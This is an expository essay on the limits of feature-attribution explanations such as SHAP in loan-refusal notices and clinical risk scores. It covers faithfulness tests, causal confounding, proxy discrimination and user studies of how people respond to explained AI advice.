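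These results don't make a refused applicant's explanation false. If the lender used the tree-based model, a faithful explanation has to describe that model, even if another model's attributions would differ. But the results are a reason to be wary of reading an attribution as an account of what makes a person risky. Thackshanaramana suggests comparing several models' attributions before reporting one. When four models' attributions largely agreed for a case, a fifth model's agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the four disagreed. Thackshanaramana set the thresholds on the same datasets, so these figures may be lower elsewhere.

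### What a reader can rule out

A correct explanation may still leave a reader knowing very little about the model. Günther and colleagues have a way to measure how much the reader has learned. They start with 𝓕, the set of all models that, as far as the reader knows, the lender or hospital might be using. Learning one person's score rules out every model that would have given that person a different score, leaving a smaller set, 𝓕_predict. The explanation then rules out any remaining model that would have led to a different explanation, leaving 𝓕_explain.

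Ruling out a few odd models isn't worth much, so they also ask whether the reader has learned anything about how the model scores other people. An explanation is *informative* if, for a random sample *S* of other people,

Pr( 𝓕_explain|*S* ⊊ 𝓕_predict|*S* ) > 0

Here "|*S*" means looking only at the scores of the people in the sample, and ⊊ means "is strictly smaller than". There must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before. Otherwise, the reader can conclude nothing about other people beyond what she could conclude from the score alone.

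Suppose a doctor knows only that a model uses two yes-or-no conditions, heart failure and kidney disease. The model gives a patient with both a score of 40, but as far as she knows, the other three kinds of patient could have any score. She then learns that heart failure contributes 20 points and kidney disease 15, compared with a patient who has neither. She can now work out that a patient with neither scores 5, and that a patient with only heart failure scores 5 points more than a patient with only kidney disease.

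The doctor still can't tell what either condition scores alone. The scores could be 15 and 10, as in the invented model, or 25 and 20, as in the version without a joint effect. So the explanation is informative, but she can't tell from it whether removing heart failure would lower the score by 30 points or by 20. If she also knew that the model just adds up its features, she could work out every score.

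Günther and colleagues prove a much more negative result for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000, and each path through the tests ends in a score. If the reader doesn't know how many tests a path may contain, SHAP values are completely uninformative.

This is because SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its scores for people who share at least one exact value with her. If the features are finely measured, almost nobody in a random sample shares her exact income or balance. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled person in a small region and give that region any score, while the rest of the tree keeps the applicant's SHAP values the same. The explanation therefore rules out no pattern of scores for those people that was possible before it.

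Shallow trees don't have this freedom. A tree with at most three splits on any path can give at most eight different scores. Once a sample includes all eight, every leaf contains someone from the sample, so no leaf is left to adjust. The SHAP values then depend at least partly on the scores of the people in the sample, so learning those values rules out some of the patterns.

A model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature is not enough either, if each contribution can depend on its feature in an arbitrarily complicated way. SHAP recovers the contributions exactly in such a model, so an applicant could correctly learn that her income of $40,000 lowered her risk score by 8 points. But the contribution of an income of $41,000 could be completely different. Seeing more explanations would not help, because a sufficiently complicated model could match any finite number of them and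 still treat the next person differently.

These theorems set a demanding standard, since they count only what a reader can rule out with certainty. They also assume finely measured features, whereas a diagnosis or a number of missed payments takes only a few values, each shared by many people. No lender uses a tree of unlimited depth, and a more typical model adds up several hundred shallow trees. In principle, one could rewrite 300 trees with three questions each as a single tree with at most 900 questions on a path, so SHAP would be informative about it. But that tree could be so intricate that the information would be of very little use, and Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries.

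They also deny that their results make such explanations wrong or useless, and accept that developers can use them as rough guides when looking for bugs. They worry about people who need to rely on an explanation in a high-stakes decision. These people need the model to be simple, and they need to know that it is. A nurse who doesn't know that the Epic Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression can't use that fact to interpret the list of factors on her screen.

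Lenders can provide this kind of knowledge by constraining their models. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network in which more overdue accounts or credit inquiries could never lower the predicted risk, and a longer credit history could never raise it. On new cases in simulated data, it scored slightly higher than an unconstrained network (0.797 against 0.787, where 0.5 is no better than chance). An applicant who knew about the constraint could be sure that fewer inquiries would never raise her predicted risk, although she wouldn't know how much they would lower it.

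### Testing an explanation for faithfulness

An auditor may not be able to settle this by testing whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers have devised many such tests, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

In their example, a model with four features, here called A to D, gives a person 20 points when all four are present. Removing only A lowers the score by 12 points, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. Three explanations, here called P, Q and R, attribute the score differently.

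| Explanation | Contributions of A, B, C, D | Average squared error in predicting each removal (lower is better) | Points lost on keeping only the top two features (lower is better) | Points lost on removing the top two features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins one test. P predicts the effect of removing any single feature perfectly. But its top two features, A and B, produce only 1 of the 20 points by themselves, because A matters mostly in combination with C and D. Q's top two retain the most points, and removing R's top two does the most damage. The model isn't a strange one, as adding a feature never lowers the score. (The last two tests come from research on text, where the tester deletes words instead of features.)

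Shanklin and colleagues think that a list of contributions has no single meaning, so each test has to assume one. They don't think any of the tests measures faithfulness badly. The sentence about heart failure is ambiguous in the same way. Its figure of 57% is too low if it means the share of the excess removed by deleting heart failure from this patient's record, which is 86%, and too high if it means the share that heart failure produces alone, which is 29%. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a test according to what the explanation is for and justify the choice.

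This seems right, so a vendor's claim to have "validated" its explanations means little unless the vendor names the test. A hospital that wants nurses to know when to discount a factor should care most about how the model's output changes without that factor. A test that keeps only the top features would be a poor guide here.

### A bank's procedure for credit notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on it. B-Shap compares a refused applicant with a single approved profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors, and gives the factors with the largest values as the reasons for the refusal.

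The percentages depend heavily on which approved profile the applicant is compared with. In one of the bank's illustrations, the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%, and the applicant's risk is 29.4%. The approved profile is very favourable, with a risk of 1.6%. Her short credit history accounts for 59% of the difference between her and this profile, and her recent credit inquiries account for 36%. But on the log-odds scale, only about 7% of the difference lies between her and the cutoff, and the rest lies between the cutoff and the approved profile. The percentages are therefore mostly about why she falls short of an excellent profile, rather than why she was refused.

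Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, since a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the two comparisons in the comments on Regulation B is with applicants who only just passed, which also supports a reference near the cutoff. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would pass. They also see drawbacks, because the cutoff's position is estimated from data and a reference that changes with every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

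Joint effects are harder to describe. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

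Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Regulation B doesn't settle how to rank factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, but they ask the bank to explain why it should divide the score evenly to choose which factors to tell an applicant about.

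A faithfulness test might not show whether the sentence describes the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test corresponds to the bank's own ranking. Among notices of the same length, the one that B-Shap selects always gets the top score on that test. A bank could report that score truthfully, but it would show only that the bank had followed its own procedure.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

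Bordt and colleagues are concerned about what happens when the person making these choices has an interest in the result. A lender that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has little reason to give her an explanation that helps her case. The lender also chooses the model, the attribution method, the method's settings and the reference population, and each choice can change the reasons it gives. In a simple example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues switched the reference from one group to everybody, and almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

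Without lying, the lender could pick whichever of several defensible explanations was hardest to contest, and an outsider would struggle to show that another was more correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for holding companies to account. They argue that an examiner who can run test cases through the model should ignore the explanations and look for discrimination directly.

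Regulators could narrow lenders' options by requiring them all to use the same method and reference, but each lender would still choose its model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even for a person on whom they agreed. A lender with two equally accurate models could choose the one that gave more convenient reasons, with almost no downside.

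The argument applies less to hospitals, because a nurse and her hospital both want the deterioration score to be right. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can point to some of the relevant factors when everyone involved has the same goal. The explanation could still mislead the nurse about joint effects or the reference case, but nobody would have chosen it for that purpose.

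## What does the sentence leave out?

Suppose a hospital names the reference case, explains the joint effects and has no reason to prefer one answer to another. "Heart failure accounts for 57% of this patient's excess risk" then describes the model accurately, and the doctor understands it as the analysts intended. She still can't tell from it what treating the heart failure would achieve, or even what the patient is at risk of. A refused loan applicant given an equally accurate sentence can't tell from it whether the lender's model works on people like her.

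### What treatment would achieve

The best-known warning about reading causes into a model comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

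Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward. Patients with asthma would die at a rate of 15% there, but they all go to intensive care, where 5% die. The model's inputs include asthma but not the treatment, so its best prediction for a patient with asthma is 5%. "Asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk by 6 percentage points" is then an accurate description of the model. If the hospital trusts the score and sends these patients home, they lose the care that made their scores low, and at least 15% of them will probably die.

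The researchers caught the problem because the rule looked absurd. Their most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could read. They feared it contained similar patterns that nobody had spotted, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression for use with patients. An attribution might have helped, since a doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would have asked why. The sentence about heart failure is riskier because it looks medically sensible, so a doctor would have no reason to question it.

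The 57% comes from a model that reflects how people with heart failure fared under the care their hospitals gave them, so it doesn't follow that better treatment would remove 57% of the excess, or any other particular share. A doctor deciding whether to book a heart failure clinic visit needs to know how similar patients do with and without one, ideally from a trial. The hospital could add a warning that the percentage is not the expected benefit of treatment, but nobody can work out that benefit from the model alone.

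This gap matters less to a loan applicant than to the lender. If recent credit inquiries lower her score, she has a reason to make fewer of them, whether or not inquiries have anything to do with repaying a loan.

### What the model predicts

"Risk" can also mean something other than the reader assumes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

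Sicker patients generally cost more, so this may have seemed a reasonable shortcut. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The model did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

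A perfect attribution for this score might well have read "heart failure accounts for 57% of the excess risk", and a doctor would have taken it as a statement about illness. Any practitioner who acts on the score needs "risk" changed to "predicted cost", but that change probably wouldn't have alerted her to the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing scores with health records for almost 50,000 patients, which is a model checker's job. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

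The Epic Deterioration Index has a milder form of the same problem. Two of the events it predicts, a move to intensive care and a rapid response call, are staff decisions. A high score may partly mean that staff tend to act early with similar patients.

A tenant-screening tool that uses a score designed for lenders might predict missed card payments when the landlord wants to know about missed rent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of US civil rights groups, wants developers to check regularly that each variable predicts outcomes such as paying the rent on time and completing the lease, and to remove any variable that doesn't. In its advice to lawmakers, it proposes that the key question should be whether someone can currently afford the rent. These are different targets, since a tenant who can easily afford a flat may still leave halfway through the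 lease. A rejected tenant whose notice gives "credit history" as the reason can't tell which target the landlord's tool predicts, if either.

### How far to trust the score

Two patients can have the same score and the same percentages even though the model has much better evidence about one of them. Suppose 10,000 past patients had the first patient's combination of conditions, and 4,000 of them returned to hospital. A common formula for the margin of error is

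1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of patients. With a rate of 40%, the margin is about 1 percentage point either way. If only 40 past patients had the second patient's combination, and 16 of them returned, the rate is still 40% but the margin is about 15 points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 55%. (A model that also learns from similar combinations may do better than this, but it will still usually be less certain about rare ones.) Both patients get the same sentence, since it only divides up the score.

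Even if a score of 40% is reliable, most patients who receive it will not return. A reader can easily forget this when looking at a list of worrying conditions. At Stanford, about four in five patients flagged by the deterioration index did not deteriorate in the period it was tested on. A nurse would be unlikely to guess this from a list of contributing factors.

A model can also be right on average and wrong about a particular group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 40 and 400 of them return, so the model looks accurate. But 200 of these patients are over 85, and 60% of them return, compared with 35% of the others. If one of these patients is a woman of 86, the attribution accurately describes her score, but the score is 20 points too low for her age group.

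It isn't obvious which group counts as "people like her". Women over 85 with heart failure who live alone are more like her than women over 85 in general, but there are fewer of them, so an estimate for them has a wider margin of error. Accuracy for a group also has several meanings. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite theorems showing that a model can't meet all the common standards of group fairness at once when the underlying rates differ. For example, a lender might want a 20% risk score to mean a 20% default rate in every group. It might also want each type of mistake (refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who won't) to be equally common in every group. It generally can't achieve both if some groups default more than others.

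Some of this would fit into a longer sentence, such as "about 40 in 100 patients with this score came back, and about 60 in 100 of those over 85". That would help the doctors and nurses who have to decide when to override a score. Someone checking the model needs the whole set of figures, including those for groups the model handles badly, which won't fit in any one patient's sentence.

### Facts that are missing or wrong

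An attribution can only divide the score among facts that the model used. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that Affirm, a US company that lends to shoppers at the checkout, has a new model that approves people its older models would have declined. Some of them have no FICO score, the best-known US credit score. A shopper whom an older model declined could have received a perfect explanation of that model's score without learning that a different model would have approved her.

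Credit files often lack bank-account records. PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has urged lenders to consider the cash flow of applicants with criminal records, because their current finances may be stronger than their credit files suggest. Suppose one of these applicants has an old default on file, a steady salary and no overdrafts in three years. If the lender's model uses only the file, "a past default accounts for 70% of the gap" may be entirely accurate, but it leaves out her salary and her lack of overdrafts because the model had no data on them.

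A lender can't list everything it didn't consider, but an applicant could look for omissions in a full list of the factors the lender did consider. The usual short list of top factors is a poor substitute, because a factor missing from it may have been considered but given little weight.

Recorded facts can also be wrong, and the calculation treats them all as true. If someone entered another patient's heart failure diagnosis in this patient's record, heart failure would still account for 57% of the excess. The hospital could add when and where the diagnosis was made so that the doctor can check it. But an error in an unlisted feature, such as the fifth-largest reason when a notice gives four, would remain hidden. The affected person has the most use for this information, since she often knows best whether her data are right.

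### Where the cutoff comes from

A lender can't simply tell a refused applicant that she missed the passing score, because Regulation B treats that as an insufficient reason (quoted in Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The rule is sensible because she would learn nothing about why her score was low. But a lender that gives proper reasons can leave out the passing score, and sometimes the passing score is what changed.

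Suppose a lender makes a profit *G* on each loan that a borrower repays and a loss *L* on each default. If an applicant's default risk is *p*, the lender expects to make (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* by lending to her. This is positive as long as

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the lender makes $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, it should approve anyone whose risk of default is below 20%. If its borrowing costs rise and the profit falls to $500, the cutoff drops to about 11%. An applicant with a 15% risk would have got the loan last month but is refused now. Her attribution hasn't changed, because her score and the model haven't. "Existing debts" is still a fair reason, since a person with less debt would have been approved, but the lender's costs are just as much a part of why she was refused.

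Staffing can also set the cutoff, as it did for Duke's readmission score, and a person's result can then depend on other people's scores. If a benefits agency has enough staff to review only the 1,000 claims with the highest risk scores each month, whether it reviews a particular claim depends partly on who else claimed that month.

A sentence can easily include the cutoff and the person's distance from it: "We estimated your risk of default at 15%, and we currently refuse applications above 11%." Many applicants would find that more useful than the attribution percentages. Someone with a risk of 12% might try again in a few months, while someone with a risk of 60% would need very different finances. The reasons for choosing the cutoff are harder to fit in, and lenders may not want competitors to see them. Supervisors, and the managers and elected officials who answer for how an agency picks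 people to investigate, need those reasons more than applicants do.

### What a feature can stand for

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, here a trait such as race that a lender must not use. Two of the three factors in the lender's sample sentence, time at address and time in job, might come from such records.

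Some proxies are fairly easy to recognise. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* points out that a ZIP code can stand for race because US neighbourhoods are still segregated. Surnames and language preferences can also stand for race or national origin. An applicant who read that her surname accounted for 30% of the gap would probably suspect discrimination. She would be less likely to suspect it if the explanation listed "time at address", though that could also be a proxy for race or national origin.

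Suppose a lender has records on 2,000 past borrowers from two ethnic groups, A and B. Borrowers in group B default more often, perhaps because they earn less, and they also move house more often.

| | Short time at address | Long time at address |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 people, 5% default | 800 people, 5% default |
| Group B | 600 people, 15% default | 400 people, 15% default |
| Everyone | 800 people, 12.5% default | 1,200 people, 8.3% default |

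Within each group, time at address makes no difference to whether people default. But a model that uses only time at address, and not ethnicity, predicts a 12.5% risk of default for people with a short stay and 8.3% for everyone else, because time at address roughly indicates which group a person belongs to. With a cutoff of 10%, the lender would refuse 60% of applicants like those in Group B and 20% of applicants like those in Group A. Each refused applicant would read, correctly, that a short time at their address raised their score.

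The lender can't fix this with a longer sentence, because the evidence is in the comparison between groups. Even if all the refused applicants shared their notices, they would see only that the same reason kept coming up. Someone has to split the records by group. That is difficult because, except for mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race. Their analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses instead.

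Comparing explanations instead of outcomes doesn't necessarily help either. Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in every way relevant to the task should get the same explanations, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

P( *E(X)* | *X*ᵣₑₗ = *x*, *A* = *a* ) = P( *E(X)* | *X*ᵣₑₗ = *x*, *A* = *b* )

Here *E(X)* is the explanation, *X*ᵣₑₗ the relevant facts about the person, and *A* the group. In their illustration, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but counts one applicant's debts more heavily and gives the other more credit for income. The test would catch that, but not the lender in the table, whose model gives everyone with a short time at their address the same score and explanation. That model would pass perfectly unless someone first decided that time at address was not a relevant fact, which is the point in dispute. Popoola and Sheppard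 warn that fair explanations don't guarantee a fair model, and argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model is fair.

### Other routes to the missing information

In fairness, nobody designed a refusal notice or a bedside display to include all this information. A notice that included accuracy figures, the history of the cutoff and a comparison of ethnic groups would run to several pages, and few applicants would read it. It makes sense to give these details separately, provided that they reach the people who need them.

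Doctors can learn about causes from their medical training, treatment guidelines and published trials, and most would not expect a risk score to replace these sources. They have less information about what a score predicts and how accurate it is. Developers must currently supply some of this information with certified US record software, but ONC has proposed dropping the requirement, and a busy nurse may never open the document that contains it. A hospital that has tested the score on its own patients could put the most useful figure on the alert, such as "about one in five patients with this alert deteriorate".

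A refused borrower has decent access to her data in some places. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A complete list would also help her see what the bank never looked at. Elsewhere in the US, her rights can depend on where the lender got a record. According to PYMNTS, if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so she at least knows whom to ask. If the lender got her rent history some other way, her rights may be different. In the EU, the GDPR gives her a general right to see her data.

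She is much less likely to learn the cutoff or how accurate the model is for people like her. Regulation B doesn't require a US lender to disclose either. If an EU lender explained how much her data would have to change for the decision to be different, she would learn roughly where the cutoff was, but not how often the model was wrong.

She has to rely on others, such as lenders and supervisors, to check for proxies. US law has banned discrimination in lending for nearly 50 years, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes lenders' compliance programmes as probably the longest-running practical example of algorithmic fairness. In 2023 Barr said that opaque models amplify the risks in lending and that supervisors would examine whether banks had proper controls (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

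This route has narrowed since the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Borrowers now have to show that a lender used a proxy on purpose, and the lender in the table may not have known it was using one. National Mortgage Professional, a trade publication, lists some remaining checks. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have fairly broad anti-discrimination laws that can cover algorithms. Freddie Mac, one of the two government-backed companies that buy US mortgages, has required bias controls and auditable records for AI since March 2026. Fannie Mae, the other, introduced its own AI rules in August and extended some of them to lenders' suppliers.

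If someone is refused a mortgage in Illinois, several organisations might therefore notice a proxy, but someone refused a store card in a state without such a law depends mostly on the lender's own compliance staff to notice it. If they find that time at address is a proxy for race and remove it from the model, future applicants will benefit, but the person already refused will probably never hear about it.

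## Do readers understand these explanations and decide better with them?

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing plain-language attributions. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products for patients before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a computer's advice. The advice came in three versions: the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, and the result with both SHAP and a clinical explanation. Clinicians were more likely to accept the advice when it included the clinical explanation than in either of the other versions.

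The study's summary covers acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the clinicians' decisions were right. Acceptance is a poor substitute for that. A common way to measure it is the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the computer advises six, and she then orders five. The weight is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice. The weight is the same whether or not the change was right. Her order improved if the patient needs six units, but if he needs two, her original plan was correct and the explanation may have contributed to her error.

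If all the advice in the experiment was sound, accepting more of it would have led to better decisions. But then the experiment couldn't show whether a clinical explanation makes bad advice just as persuasive, which a hospital would want to know before adding these explanations to every screen.

Researchers tend to measure one or two of four outcomes: whether readers like an explanation, whether they accept the advice that comes with it, whether they understand it, and whether they make correct decisions. Few studies of clinicians measure enough of these to show how they are related. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, an early version of a research review, counted only five studies that measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.

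### Liking an explanation

Clinicians often like SHAP charts. The heart-care professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the bars and colours for giving them a quick overview, though one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Several found the labels and units unclear at first, but a brief explanation resolved this, and most then called the chart intuitive.

One clinician liked the chart because its top factor, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". A clinician learns more from a factor she didn't expect, so it would help to know what she does when she sees one.

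### What readers think the percentages mean

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested understanding directly with 94 members of the public and 69 UK medical students. Participants read about invented patients with possible stomach or gullet cancer and saw each patient's risk according to QCancer, a regression model for predicting cancer, along with an explanation.

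Everyone saw some explanations as a chart of SHAP percentages. The others used a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which changes one feature at a time to the value of a healthy baseline patient and reports how much the risk changes. Half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and half as text. One of the invented patients was a woman of 65 with a risk of 31.9%, and these were her five largest factors by this method:

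| Feature | Fall in risk if changed to the baseline | Risk that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 points | 1.1% |
| Age 65 (baseline 40) | 28.7 points | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 points | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 points | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 points | 20.6% |

The five falls add up to about 111 points, far more than her whole risk, because of joint effects like the one between heart failure and kidney disease.

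Most participants could name the most important feature. About 72% of the public and 86% of the students got it right for at least three of the four patients they saw. So the explanations seem to show people which facts counted most.

Far fewer participants knew what the percentages meant. Rago and colleagues then asked them to pick the correct meaning from four descriptions, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The estimated success rates, converted from odds, were about 32% among the public and 24% among the students for SHAP, and about 24% and 39% for Occlusion-1. Only the students' rate for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. The participants had just read a note giving the Occlusion-1 answer in nearly the same words.

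One of the wrong options was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", which is probably close to how many people would read "heart failure accounts for 57% of the excess risk". Rago and colleagues accept that the question may have been too difficult, but they also point out that the descriptions were simple, so the poor results are a reason to doubt that people understand attributions.

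The test was lenient in that participants could choose the correct description without knowing what the percentages in the explanation meant. The text version told them that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". This meant percentage points, so the woman's risk without the symptom would be 1.1%. But a reader could just as easily think the symptom made her risk about 31% higher than it would otherwise be, in which case her risk without it would be about 24%. UK guidance sets the threshold for referring patients with suspected cancer at 3%, which is above the first figure and below the second.

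People felt they understood the text better than the charts. On a scale from 0 to 10, members of the public rated their understanding at 6.6 for the Occlusion-1 text, 5.5 for a chart of the same information and 5.6 for the SHAP chart. Some of the legal experts who assessed SHAP charts for loan refusals also expected text to be clearer. But Rago and colleagues found no evidence that participants recognised the meaning of Occlusion-1 percentages better than that of SHAP percentages. They didn't compare text and charts on that question, so text may still help a little.

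They also didn't test SHAP values as text, because they could not see how to write a version that was both true to SHAP and easy to understand. They thought an approximation might misrepresent the method. "Heart failure accounts for 57% of the excess risk" is such an approximation, so the study gives more reason to doubt sentences like it than its ratings for text suggest.

Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPs who saw QCancer's estimate changed how inclined they were to refer a patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up, a chart of the features' relative weights did not make GPs trust or use the estimate more.

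### Loan decisions with bars and counterfactuals

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) measured whether people made correct decisions. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of lending, to accept or refuse eight loan applications. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

Cau and Spano picked loans on which the AI was right only five times out of eight, to see whether people would follow its wrong predictions. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy in testing. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, three similar past applications, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

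Cau and Spano expected people with the SHAP bars to be the most accurate. The bars seemed to raise accuracy somewhat, but the result (*p* = 0.035) did not meet the significance threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The result for counterfactuals (*p* = 0.015) narrowly missed it too.

A follow-up analysis separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 on the loans the AI got wrong, which more than doubles the odds. On the loans it got right, the increase was 0.84 smaller, leaving almost no effect. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the AI is already right, and they emphasise that people relied more on correct predictions. Their results seem to fit a simpler explanation, that counterfactuals mostly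 helped people reject the AI's mistakes. This would be an important benefit, but the analysis was exploratory and each person saw only three loans that the AI got wrong.

People also rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP bars. A bank that asked staff which explanations were clearest would probably have chosen the bars, without good evidence that they led to better decisions. Some people who saw the bars weren't satisfied either, and ten wanted to know why the features had the weights they did.

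The AI's stated confidence had a strong effect. When it was high, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as great, even though the AI was right on only two of the four loans it was most confident about. (Those loans may also have looked more clear-cut to people.)

### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases from images. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

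Each person saw 12 images and received the AI's answer with its confidence. Some also got a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model. For the lay people, the AI was right on exactly ten images and wrong on two. Their accuracy without help was 69.7%, and the AI changed it as follows, in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
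|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall results, but only because the AI was usually right. They made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. This added 4.8 points to the benefit of a correct answer and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. On these figures, a written explanation is better than the bare answer as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3), so written explanations could look helpful even with a fairly poor AI.

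When the AI was right, lay people trusted written explanations more than the other kinds, even when dermatologists had rated the text as poor. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The doctors' results were quite different. Their task was harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the answer with a written explanation by 17.7 points. The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, so adding written explanations may not have reduced the doctors' accuracy, but there is no evidence that it improved it.

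Wrong answers from the AI barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues think expertise protected them, and medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and the experiment may make doctors look more resistant to wrong advice than they are. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the later version of the research review, concludes, less optimistically, that clinicians perform substantially worse when the AI is wrong and often can't tell good advice from bad. Jabbour and colleagues had already reported in JAMA in 2023 that explanations did not offset the effect of a biased model.

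Written explanations helped the doctors judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. This is useful to a doctor deciding whether to ask for a second opinion.

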